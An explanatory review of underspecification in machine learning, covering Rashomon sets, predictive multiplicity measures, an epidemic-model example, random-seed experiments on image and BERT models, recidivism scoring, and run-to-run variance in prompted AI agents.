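# Underspecification as a cause of behavioural variance in machine learning models and AI agents

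## What underspecification is and which kinds of variance it can cause

A training procedure or an instruction is underspecified when several different behaviours satisfy it equally well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that linguists know underspecification as a common feature of human language. Machine learning researchers use the term more specifically, for cases where two models get the same score on a test but behave differently in use because the test didn't measure the behaviour in which they differ.

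Training a machine learning model means adjusting a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. Developers keep some examples from the same source out of training and score the model on them afterwards. This score, the held-out performance, is the usual evidence that the model has learned more than the particular examples it was trained on. The starting values of the numbers and the order of the examples are random, and a single number, the random seed, determines them.

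A large language model produces text one fragment at a time and takes its task from a prompt, a written instruction from a user or developer. A tool-using agent runs such a model in a loop. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the user's request, calls a tool, such as one that sends an email or changes a file, and gets back the result. The model then calls another tool, asks the user a question or returns a final answer.

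The standard definition for trained models comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). A pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the same thing as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital might need a classifier of retinal photographs that will also work with next year's camera. If every held-out photograph comes from the present cameras, the test score doesn't show whether the classifier will work with the new one, and whether it does may depend on the random seed.

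*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in a prompt as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Its example is a prompt for a travel adviser that sets a friendly tone and rules out bookings but doesn't mention visas. One reply to a request about a week's trip to China includes a reminder of the entry rules and another omits it, but both are consistent with the prompt.

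The two definitions have the same form, but "equally well" is more precise in the first, because held-out performance is a number and a researcher can state how small a difference to ignore. In the second, people must judge whether a reply without the visa reminder satisfies the travel prompt as well as a reply with it. A developer who thinks the reminder is obvious might deny that the prompt was underspecified.

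### A worked example from epidemiology

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with the SIR model, a simple model of an epidemic. It divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed shares, S, I and R. Each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day when everyone else is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The infected share therefore changes at the rate βSI − I/D. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the infected share grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually.

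Three pairs of values with the same early growth lead to very different epidemics:

| β (per day) | D (days) | Growth per day, β − 1/D | R₀ = βD | Peak share infected at one time | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 40% | 98% |

In all three, cases double about every 2.3 days. The three differ in R₀, the number of people one infected person infects at the outset, and R₀ alone determines the size of the epidemic. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (Faris, 2021) gives the derivation. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R yields dS/dR = −R₀S, so S = e^(−R₀R). Infections peak when each case produces exactly one more, at S = 1/R₀ and hence R = (ln R₀)/R₀. Since the three shares add up to 1, the peak infected share is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. The values in the last column come from solving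 1 − R = e^(−R₀R), which holds at the end of the epidemic.

A modeller who held back the last few days of early counts as a test would learn nothing about the peak, because all three pairs would predict those days equally well. Which pair the modeller reports then depends on something other than the data, such as the value of D from which the fitting program starts its search. If different runs start from different values, the forecasts range from 3% to 40%. If every run starts from D = 5 and stays near it, every run forecasts about 23%, but their agreement is no evidence that the forecast is right. The problem is equally underspecified in both cases, but the forecasts vary only in the first.

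Epidemiologists had met this difficulty in practice. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) fits the same early growth curve with infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days and obtains R₀ values of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* finds that the plausible parameter combinations soon narrow to those that give about the same growth rate, but that the parameters describing the mechanism take far longer to pin down. In *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Keeling and Dyson (2024) fitted an SIR model to simulated hospital admissions that peaked on day 50. Fits to the first 40 days reliably recovered only the growth rate.

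Later data narrowed the estimate of the infectious period but could not separate the share of people susceptible at the start from the share of infections that lead to hospitalisation. The model multiplies these two shares, so even data from after the peak determined only their product. More data of the same sort can therefore help determine some parameters, but others need a different sort, such as the detailed records of transmission within households that Keeling and Dyson suggest.

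### Three neighbouring problems

Misspecification means that someone asked for the wrong thing. A programming task discussed by Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, shows the difference. It asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and strings. The models they tested returned the largest number of either type; the developer's tests expected the largest whole number. The request admits both readings, so it is underspecified. Had it asked outright for the largest number of either type, it would have been misspecified: a faithful program would fail the tests, and no second reading would be available to rescue it. (Statisticians use "misspecification" for something else, a family of models that cannot contain the process behind the data.)

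A structural conflict arises when the best predictor on the training distribution must behave wrongly in use. Suppose doctors draw on the skin around suspicious moles more often than around harmless ones. Ink then predicts cancer in the photographs, and a classifier that uses the ink can outscore one that ignores it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a study in which a classifier rated several harmless moles as more suspicious because of markings beside them. A new random seed would not fix this, because the same mistake also raises the score on the held-out photographs. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat underspecification as a separate failure from structural conflict. If the look of the mole is enough for the top score, however, a model that ignores the ink does as well as one that uses it, and the pipeline is only underspecified.

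Plain noise is variation that would remain if nothing were missing from the request. If an agent adds the same column of figures correctly nine times in ten, the tenth result is noise, because the column has only one correct sum. Some noise comes from sampling, the random choice among likely next fragments of text, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Results can vary even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely fragment and so produce the same output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. At temperature 0, the share that one agent solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute this to the agents' environments and to the systems that run the models, where causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the grouping of requests into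 batches can change the output.

Noise and missing information are hard to separate in such figures. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text, and each early difference then affected everything after it. A rounding error matters most when two continuations are almost equally likely, and missing information in the task may make them so. The experiment measures how much the agents vary, but not how much of the variation comes from each source.

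### Where variance shows up

Between-model variance is the difference in behaviour among separately trained models or successive versions of a model. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated it by training models that differed only in the random seed. Developers who build on a commercial model encounter it when the supplier updates the model. Yang and colleagues found that, when prompts didn't ask for replies that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version. An update may also change the training data and methods, so this is weaker evidence of underspecified training than a comparison of models that differ only in the seed.

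Variance across prompt wordings occurs when the same model performs differently depending on how a task is phrased. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that named the task and the permitted answers. They switched sampling off and counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% accuracy across the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The fuller prompts raised the average to 57.0% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.6 points. But on a set of news articles, the fuller prompts did worse than the minimal ones for every base model tested. On this evidence, missing information accounts for some of the sensitivity to wording, but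 not all of it.

Run-to-run variance is the variation in behaviour when one fixed model repeats the same task from the same prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs of tool-using agents built on six models. Repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order (an average consistency score of 0.87) but differed more in the arguments they passed to those tools (0.69). A consistent sequence of tools was associated with task success, but differences in arguments had no significant relation to it. Much run-to-run variance may therefore be harmless, as when two differently worded searches find the same record.

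Other variance is harmful. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 on all three. *SaaS-Bench* interprets Doubao's record as a deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because Gemini also scored 0.10 twice and then scored 0.70.

A few identical runs are weak evidence that the next run will behave the same way, as a formula in Richter and Papadakis's study shows. If k independent runs all produce the same behaviour, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next run produces a different one is at most ε, where k is log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up. Showing with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5% takes 59 identical runs. At the same confidence, three identical runs show only that it is at most about 63%.

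Consistent behaviour, even over a long series of samples, doesn't show that the behaviour is right. In the maximum-value task, the models repeatedly returned the largest number of either type. Richter and Papadakis use the term semantic collapse for cases like this, where repeated samples all adopt one reading of a request that has several. Collapse is harmless when that reading is the intended one, but the outputs alone don't show whether it is. The epidemic forecasts that all start from D = 5 fail in the same way.

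### Gaps resolved in training and gaps resolved in use

Training resolves the gap in its specification once. The finished retinal classifier either works with the new camera or does not, and the result is the same at every clinic that installs it. A researcher who wants to see the alternatives has to train more models. With a gap in an instruction, a model has to resolve it again each time it acts on the instruction. An example from She and colleagues is a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment. Paying, refusing, notifying the user and asking for confirmation all fit the instruction.

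Context can resolve underspecification. She and her colleagues use this to distinguish it from ambiguity, which is a property of the words themselves. The same words can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. An agent can check the earlier exchange or ask the user, but the finished retinal classifier has no comparable way to find out what the hospital wanted.

Gaps in training and gaps in instructions are still related, because training shapes the tendency to pay rather than ask. If training left that tendency open, two models trained in the same way could differ in it, just as two image classifiers can differ on images from a new camera, while each behaved the same way on every run. Someone who tested only one of them would see steady behaviour and might conclude that the instruction was clear. Training might instead push all such models towards the same habit, in which case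 comparing them would reveal no more than repeating one. The deep learning evidence comes from comparing many models trained alike, whereas run-to-run studies of agents repeat one model many times. Whether evidence about gaps in training is informative about gaps in instructions depends on whether models trained alike differ in such habits or share them.

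## How sets of equally good models are defined, measured and narrowed

Before deep learning made the problem prominent, statisticians already knew that many models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, describes an analyst who has 30 variables and wants the best prediction equation that uses only five of them. The analyst can choose from about 140,000 combinations, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. In Breiman's three example equations, only one variable appears more than once, so each equation would lead the analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories.

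Breiman had seen this effect in his own experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get quite a different decision tree (a model that predicts through a series of yes/no questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Researchers later ran the same kind of experiment on deep networks.

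He was mainly worried about explanation. Two equations with different variables may still give nearly the same prediction for each person, in which case the choice between them matters to a scientist but hardly affects the people whose outcomes are predicted. Later researchers therefore needed to define the set of good models and separately measure how much their predictions differ.

### The near-optimal set

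The definition starts from a class H of permitted models and a baseline h₀, normally the model in H with the lowest error. If R(h) is the error of model h, the near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set, contains every h in H for which

R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

The margin ε is the performance loss the analyst is willing to ignore. Predictive multiplicity exists when at least one model in the set predicts a different outcome from the baseline model in at least one case.

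The set depends on the margin ε, whose value the data don't determine. On a test of 1,000 cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A margin of 0.1 points would therefore exclude models whose lower scores could easily be due to chance, while a margin of 10 points would admit models that developers would reject as too inaccurate.

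The set of equally good models also depends on H, the class of models considered. Choosing five of 30 variables, as in Breiman's example, allows about 140,000 combinations, while choosing two allows only 435, so a narrower class usually leaves fewer competitors. Widening the class can also shrink the set, because the best model's error, which serves as the baseline, may fall. Suppose the best linear model errs on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, so the set includes every linear model with an error of up to 21%. If the analyst adds neural networks to the class and one of them errs on only 15%, the limit falls to 16% and all the linear models drop out.

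The choice of error measure also matters. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that disagreement varies considerably depending on whether the competing models come close to the best training loss, the best ranking of high-risk above low-risk cases, or the best match between predicted and observed frequencies. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and concluded that most had defined the set too narrowly. They propose using a list of measures, each with its own threshold, and putting two models in the same set when the difference between them is within the threshold on every measure. Their definition also allows models built from differently processed data. But two models that both match a third may not match each other. With a threshold of one percentage point, a model that scores 81% matches models that score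 80% and 82%, but those two don't match each other. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline avoids this problem.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

In 2020, Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of disagreement, which Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji restate in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026). Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one competing model decides differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases that any single competing model decides differently from the baseline.

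An example with ten yes/no cases shows the difference. The baseline gets cases 1 and 2 wrong, model A gets 2 and 3 wrong, and model B gets 4 and 5 wrong. All three therefore score 80% and belong to the near-optimal set even at ε = 0.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Cases 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Model A | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
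| Model B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Does A or B differ from the baseline? | yes (both) | yes (B) | yes (A) | yes (B) | yes (B) | no |

Model A differs from the baseline on two of the ten cases and model B on four. They overlap on case 2, where both give the same wrong answer, so at least one competitor differs from the baseline on five cases and ambiguity is 0.5. Discrepancy is 0.4 because model B, which differs most from the baseline, does so on four of the ten cases. The developer's choice among the three equally accurate models decides the outcome for the person in case 3 but does not affect the person in case 6.

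The models' error rates limit discrepancy. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so models that each err on 20% of cases can differ on at most 40%, a limit B already reaches. Ambiguity can go higher because it counts every case on which any competitor disagrees with the baseline. If four competitors erred on cases 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10, ambiguity would be 1 and discrepancy still 0.4. The measures can also rank real tasks differently. Among the tasks in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, a rearrest task had the worst discrepancy and a sleep apnoea task the worst ambiguity.

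Average agreement is the chance that two models drawn at random from the set decide a case alike. It avoids giving one dissenting model as much weight as fifty, and in the example it is 67%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proves the lowest average agreement possible for a given average error. If r of K models get a case wrong, r(K − r) pairs disagree on it. For a fixed number of errors, the total number of disagreements is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The three models above make six errors. If these fell on six different cases, agreement would be 60%, the lowest possible, and if all three models erred on the same two cases, it would be 100%. For a large pool with average error L, the lower limit is close to 1 − 2L(1 − L).

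These measures differ from the variance statisticians usually study, which is how much one learning method's predictions change when the training sample changes. Ganesh and colleagues point out that multiplicity includes differences arising from all the choices a developer makes, but only among models good enough to deploy.

All of these figures are for cases from the same source as the training data, where low error limits disagreement. Two models that each err on 1% of held-out cases can differ on at most 2% of them. That limit doesn't apply to photographs from a new camera, on which either model may do much worse. A low ambiguity score is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would compare on a stress test, which evaluates behaviour that held-out performance doesn't measure.

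### Searching the set

Researchers can describe the whole set only for simple classes of model. Programs can list every near-optimal decision tree, provided the trees have few splits. For linear regression, the set is an ellipsoid centred on the best-fitting coefficients, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, so no list is needed. Moving the coefficients away from their best values by a vector d raises the mean squared error by dᵀΣd, where Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs. The set contains every model for which this increase is at most the tolerance ε.

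Suppose two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.98. Raising both coefficients by d adds 3.96d² to the error, while raising one and lowering the other by d adds only 0.04d². For the same ε, the coefficients can therefore change about ten times as much in opposite directions as they can in the same direction. The data determine their sum well but their difference poorly. Similarly, early case counts determine an epidemic's growth rate but not the separate causes of that growth.

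Neural networks have no such simple description, so researchers sample them. The most direct way is to retrain the network with other random seeds or settings. Each new model requires a full training run, and the sample contains only models that the training method tends to find, so it may miss near-optimal networks that no ordinary run would reach.

Another technique uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Developers normally use it only during training. If it is left on afterwards, it turns one trained network into thousands of slightly different ones, and the researcher keeps those whose error stays within the margin. Baltz and colleagues describe this as needing much less computation than retraining or weight perturbation, in which a program adjusts a trained network's weights to change its predictions as much as possible while keeping its error within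 the margin. Weight perturbation can uncover extreme disagreements that random sampling would miss. Because both techniques start from one trained network, they are unlikely to reach a model that solves the task in a quite different way.

With the baseline fixed, adding a model to the set can raise ambiguity and discrepancy but never lower them, so an incomplete search gives lower bounds for both. A high value is strong evidence of disagreement if every model found belongs to the set, but a low value may only mean that the search was too narrow.

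### How much good models disagree in practice

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) asked which random choices in training cause the most disagreement. They used five data sets: spoken letters, handwritten digits, simulated waveforms, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, only in the order of the training data or only in the units that dropout switched off. In a further pool, all three varied. They repeated this for four batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment of its weights) and set ε at ten values from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

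On the three data sets without images, accuracy varied most in pools of models that differed in their starting weights. Fewer of these models therefore fell within a given margin of the best one, but those that did disagreed with each other the most. Changing the data order or the dropout choices generally gave larger sets whose members agreed more. The number of good models is thus a poor guide to how much the choice among them matters. Even when two networks predicted the same class for the same input, the features that appeared to drive the prediction often differed, particularly if the networks had started from different weights. On the image data sets, which source of randomness was varied made much less difference. Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to the images or to the different type of network they used for them. They had submitted the work for peer review but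 not yet published it in a journal.

On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks classified about 86% of the test images correctly. An image counts as ambiguous if any two models in the set disagree on it. This is equivalent to checking whether any model disagrees with a baseline from the set, because two models that disagree can't both agree with the baseline. Two networks that are each wrong on about 14% of images can disagree on at most about 28%, so replacing one network with another wouldn't change half the answers. The 50% combines disagreements across the whole set. Ambiguity was typically below 20% on pictures of clothing, which were easier to classify.

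Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. With researchers from the Catalan justice department, they turned the legal rules for recidivism into a program that labelled more than 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019. They then built scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features, such as education and age at first offence, and required that an adverse feature never lower the score. They searched the models within 1% of the best one for those whose error rates differed least between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs from different seeds produced 78 models.

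The points that these models assigned to each feature varied widely, but two models chosen at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019. If the models were wrong about a third of the time, average agreement between pairs in a pool of this size could have been as low as about 55%, so their mistakes must have overlapped heavily. All 78 models gave the same label to nearly 70% of the 1,881 people in the test. The remaining 560 or so could get a different label depending on which model was used, and most of them had scores close to the threshold.

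Earlier studies of recidivism often found more disagreement among models. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements ruled out many competing models, since models in the earlier studies only had to be accurate. If so, developers can reduce underspecification by including more of what they want in the training procedure. The evidence is only suggestive, because the search also stopped at a time limit, before proving that its solutions were the best, and a longer search might have found models that disagree more.

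### Choosing among the models

The oldest remedy is to average the models' predictions. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which combining many four-variable models gave more accurate and more stable predictions than a single one. Averaging needs no new information, but without any it can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. If 90 of 100 classifiers rely on ink marks around a mole and ten rely on the mole itself, the majority vote will depend on the ink marks. The number of models that rely on a feature reflects how easily the training method finds it, which may have nothing to do with what the user wants.

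In *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad deliberately search for alternative models by training several on the same task under an independence constraint, which forces each to find different predictive features. Ordinary training misses most of these features. They measure how underspecified the task is by counting the models they can train this way before the useful features run out. They then combine a chosen set of the features into one predictor, which did better on data from new conditions. Choosing the features requires knowledge of the task from outside the data set, because held-out performance can't identify the model that will work elsewhere without further assumptions.

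*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn, follows a similar plan but uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions. Suppose every cancerous mole in a hospital's training photographs has ink around it and no harmless mole does. The method would work as follows.

1. Train two classifiers together so that both fit the labelled photographs. Ink and appearance predict the labels equally well, so nothing yet separates them.
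2. At the same time, show both classifiers unlabelled photographs from another clinic, where doctors also mark harmless moles, and reward them for giving different answers there. One way to satisfy both demands is for one classifier to use the ink and the other the mole.
3. Pick out the new photographs on which they disagree and ask a doctor to label a few.
4. Keep the classifier that agrees with the doctor.

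The last two steps can require very few labels. When two classifiers disagree on a yes/no case, exactly one is right. If the better one is right in 90% of these disputes, choosing the classifier that is right in most of five correctly labelled disputes identifies it 99% of the time. Randomly selected photographs would be less efficient, because the doctor would also label cases on which the classifiers agree. Step 2 is harder, because pushing classifiers to differ can also produce one that relies on the lighting or on nothing useful. If no candidate uses the mole's appearance, the doctor's labels can only identify the least bad one.

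Haghighat and colleagues instead edit the models until they agree. They start with the 25 best models from a varied collection and use held-back labelled cases to correct them in three ways. Outlier correction changes recorded labels that strongly contradict the good models' average prediction. Local patching uses the labelled cases most similar to a new one. If a model errs mostly in one direction on those cases, its prediction for the new case is shifted the other way. Pairwise reconciliation takes the two models that disagree most, finds the cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other, and corrects whichever model has the larger error on those cases.

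Pairwise reconciliation corrects a model by a weighted average of two shifts, one towards the true labels and one towards the original average of all the models. Suppose the worse model gives an average probability of 0.7 on the disputed cases, 40% of those cases are positive, and the original average of all the models is 0.6. With equal weights, the shift is half of −0.3 plus half of −0.1, or −0.2, which lowers the worse model's average to 0.5. The program keeps the change only if it reduces the error on these cases, applies the same shift to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction, and then moves on to the next pair.

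On one income data set, one recidivism data set and two census tasks, pairwise reconciliation cut the rate at which models gave clearly different probabilities by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to plain averaging. But a measure of how well predictions matched the outcomes of similar labelled cases improved by only 1% to 5%. Haghighat and colleagues explain that reconciliation can't correct a bias that all the models share, because it acts only where they disagree. Local patching improved the match more, but lowered accuracy when they used it alone.

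Reconciliation adds a further sample from the same source to the training data. This sample can show which of two models is worse on the kind of case already in the data set, but not which would work in another clinic. The procedure would not change models that rely on the same ink. Outlier correction carries a further risk because it assumes that a label is wrong if it contradicts all the good models. If the case is a rare form of the disease, the correction removes the evidence that the models have missed it.

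Singh and Castillo take their extra information from the legal principle that criminal courts resolve doubt in favour of the accused. They therefore give each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. Among people released in 2019, this method wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for their scoring systems without the fairness search. It missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. With 29% of the group reoffending, that is roughly 200 fewer people wrongly flagged and 75 more reoffenders missed. Whether this is an improvement depends on the relative weight given to the two errors, which cannot be determined from recidivism data.

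### Arbitrary treatment and freedom of choice

Most writers on multiplicity regard it as a problem for the individual. Ganesh and colleagues repeat a comparison with a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. In machine learning, the developer flips the coin by choosing a random seed, and the defendant never learns of it. They think the harm depends on whether the person has other chances. A job applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but a defendant has one hearing. Multiplicity may also affect some groups more than others. In the rearrest task in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics.

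If several hundred models predict equally well, a developer can pick one that is simpler or fairer without losing accuracy. Breiman, however, thought that accurate prediction generally required complex models, and his comparisons of a single decision tree with a "forest" of many trees mostly supported this. On images of printed letters, the single tree erred on 12.4% of cases and the forest on 3.4%. On diabetes records, though, the tree's error rate was 25.3%, close to the forest's 24.2%.

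Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that simplicity and accuracy are compatible. Apicella and colleagues cite research that helps reconcile the two positions. Noisier data tend to enlarge the set of near-optimal models, and a large set is more likely to contain simple ones. A person's future health or conduct is harder to predict than the identity of a printed letter, so simple models have a better chance of performing well on health or conduct. The Catalan study fits this pattern. Its points-based scoring systems averaged 70.0% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on reoffenders and the accuracy on everyone else), compared with 70.7% for CatBoost, a much more complex method that an outside audit had recommended.

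The case that models can be made fairer without losing accuracy is weaker. In the Catalan study, the search for fairer models reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to 5 percentage points on the test data. The gain was small, because the scoring systems from before the search already had average gaps of only 2.5 points in false alarms and 5.9 points in missed reoffenders on that data. Ganesh and colleagues also warn that a company can search a large set of models for one that happens to do well on a regulator's fairness measure but treats people no better. The more models the company tries, the more likely it is to find one that passes by chance, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

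Both views assume that different developers end up with different models. Ganesh and colleagues describe how common habits, such as adopting the most popular architecture or the same pre-trained model, lead developers to similar models instead. An arbitrary choice that would have led one employer to reject an applicant then leads every employer to reject them. Some researchers therefore propose deliberate randomness in such decisions, so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

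## How a random seed changes what a deep learning model does

D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose training varied only in an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed, to find out how much equally good models differ in new conditions. Their experiments used photographs, medical images, text and genetic data. They published the first version in 2020 and the journal version in 2022.

### The protocol and its three checks

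The protocol has three steps.

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only the seed or another detail that the developer has no reason to care about.
2. Score every model on held-out data to confirm that they all belong to the near-optimal set.
3. Run stress tests and compare the models' behaviour.

Some of the stress tests compare a model's accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a different source, such as photographs from another camera. A third kind changes one detail of an input, for example from "a man" to "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

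If every model did equally badly on a stress test, the cause could be a structural conflict or a hard test. Where the models differed, D'Amour and colleagues made three checks before attributing the differences to underspecification.

They compared the variation in stress-test scores with the variation in held-out scores, because a spread of half a point on a stress test means little if held-out scores also vary by half a point. Where the two tests used different scales, they compared the stress-test variation with the differences between well-known models of other designs.

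They then tested whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, mostly using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. A high correlation would suggest that the near-optimal set was defined too loosely. A developer could then avoid the problem by keeping the model with the best held-out score.

The last check was for systematic differences, where one model treats a whole type of input differently from another. Without them, the variation might come from scattered mistakes whose total happens to differ between models.

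### Photographs and medical images

D'Amour and colleagues used different seeds to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such models would be about 11 points apart.

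D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, all starting from the same model pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They varied the seed of the final training stage and the way they drew the starting weights for it. BiT averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on distorted ones, but its accuracy still depended on these arbitrary choices. The standard deviation across copies was only 0.8 points on pixelated images, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, more than double that of ResNet-50. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on distorted ones for either classifier.

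ObjectNet, a more natural test than pixelation, consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy on it varied little between copies of the same model, with standard deviations of 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT, but the individual answers differed much more. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. For BiT the figures were 25% and 9%.

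One of the medical experiments used a model, intended for clinics, that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training, and tested them on a camera type absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 test images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test found that the smaller number was unlikely to explain the wider spread (p = 0.007).

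For two of the ten models, the predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on all four familiar cameras. On the fifth camera, the quality of the match differed markedly between the two models. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed probability could therefore send quite different numbers of patients to a specialist depending on which of the two models it had installed, and the standard test would not reveal this difference.

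The evidence from the skin-condition classifier is weaker. Ten copies varied more in accuracy on some skin types than on the whole test set, but accuracy varies more in small groups anyway. To allow for this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs and checked how often accuracy varied as much in the resulting random groups as in the real ones. It did in 29% of the shuffles for skin type II but only 3% for type IV, so the type IV result looks more systematic. But they tested four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it gives more reason to test further than to conclude that the variation depends on skin type.

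### Language models that learn different shortcuts

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers first pretrain it to fill in missing words in a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it briefly on labelled examples of a particular task. Each stage has its own random seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the large version, which has 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task.

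In one task the model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The models' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured how strongly each model associated occupations with men or women. For each occupation, D'Amour and colleagues calculated a difference such as

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

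The difference should be zero, because the sentence about the doctor gives no information about gender. They correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models with the same training and nearly the same test score, so these models relied on occupational stereotypes to very different degrees.

A second task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had compared systems of quite different types and found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed altered this behaviour about as much as changing the type of system. Held-out accuracy was only weakly correlated with this behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity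 and 0.08 for pronouns. A developer could therefore look for a less stereotyped model without expecting to lose much accuracy.

Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. The F statistic compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation among fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model, and is about 1 when the pretraining seed makes no difference. It was 9.7 for the gender measure in sentence similarity and 7.9 for the one in pronoun resolution. Many developers download one pretrained model and fine-tune it themselves, so they will not see the variation between pretraining runs however many times they repeat the fine-tuning.
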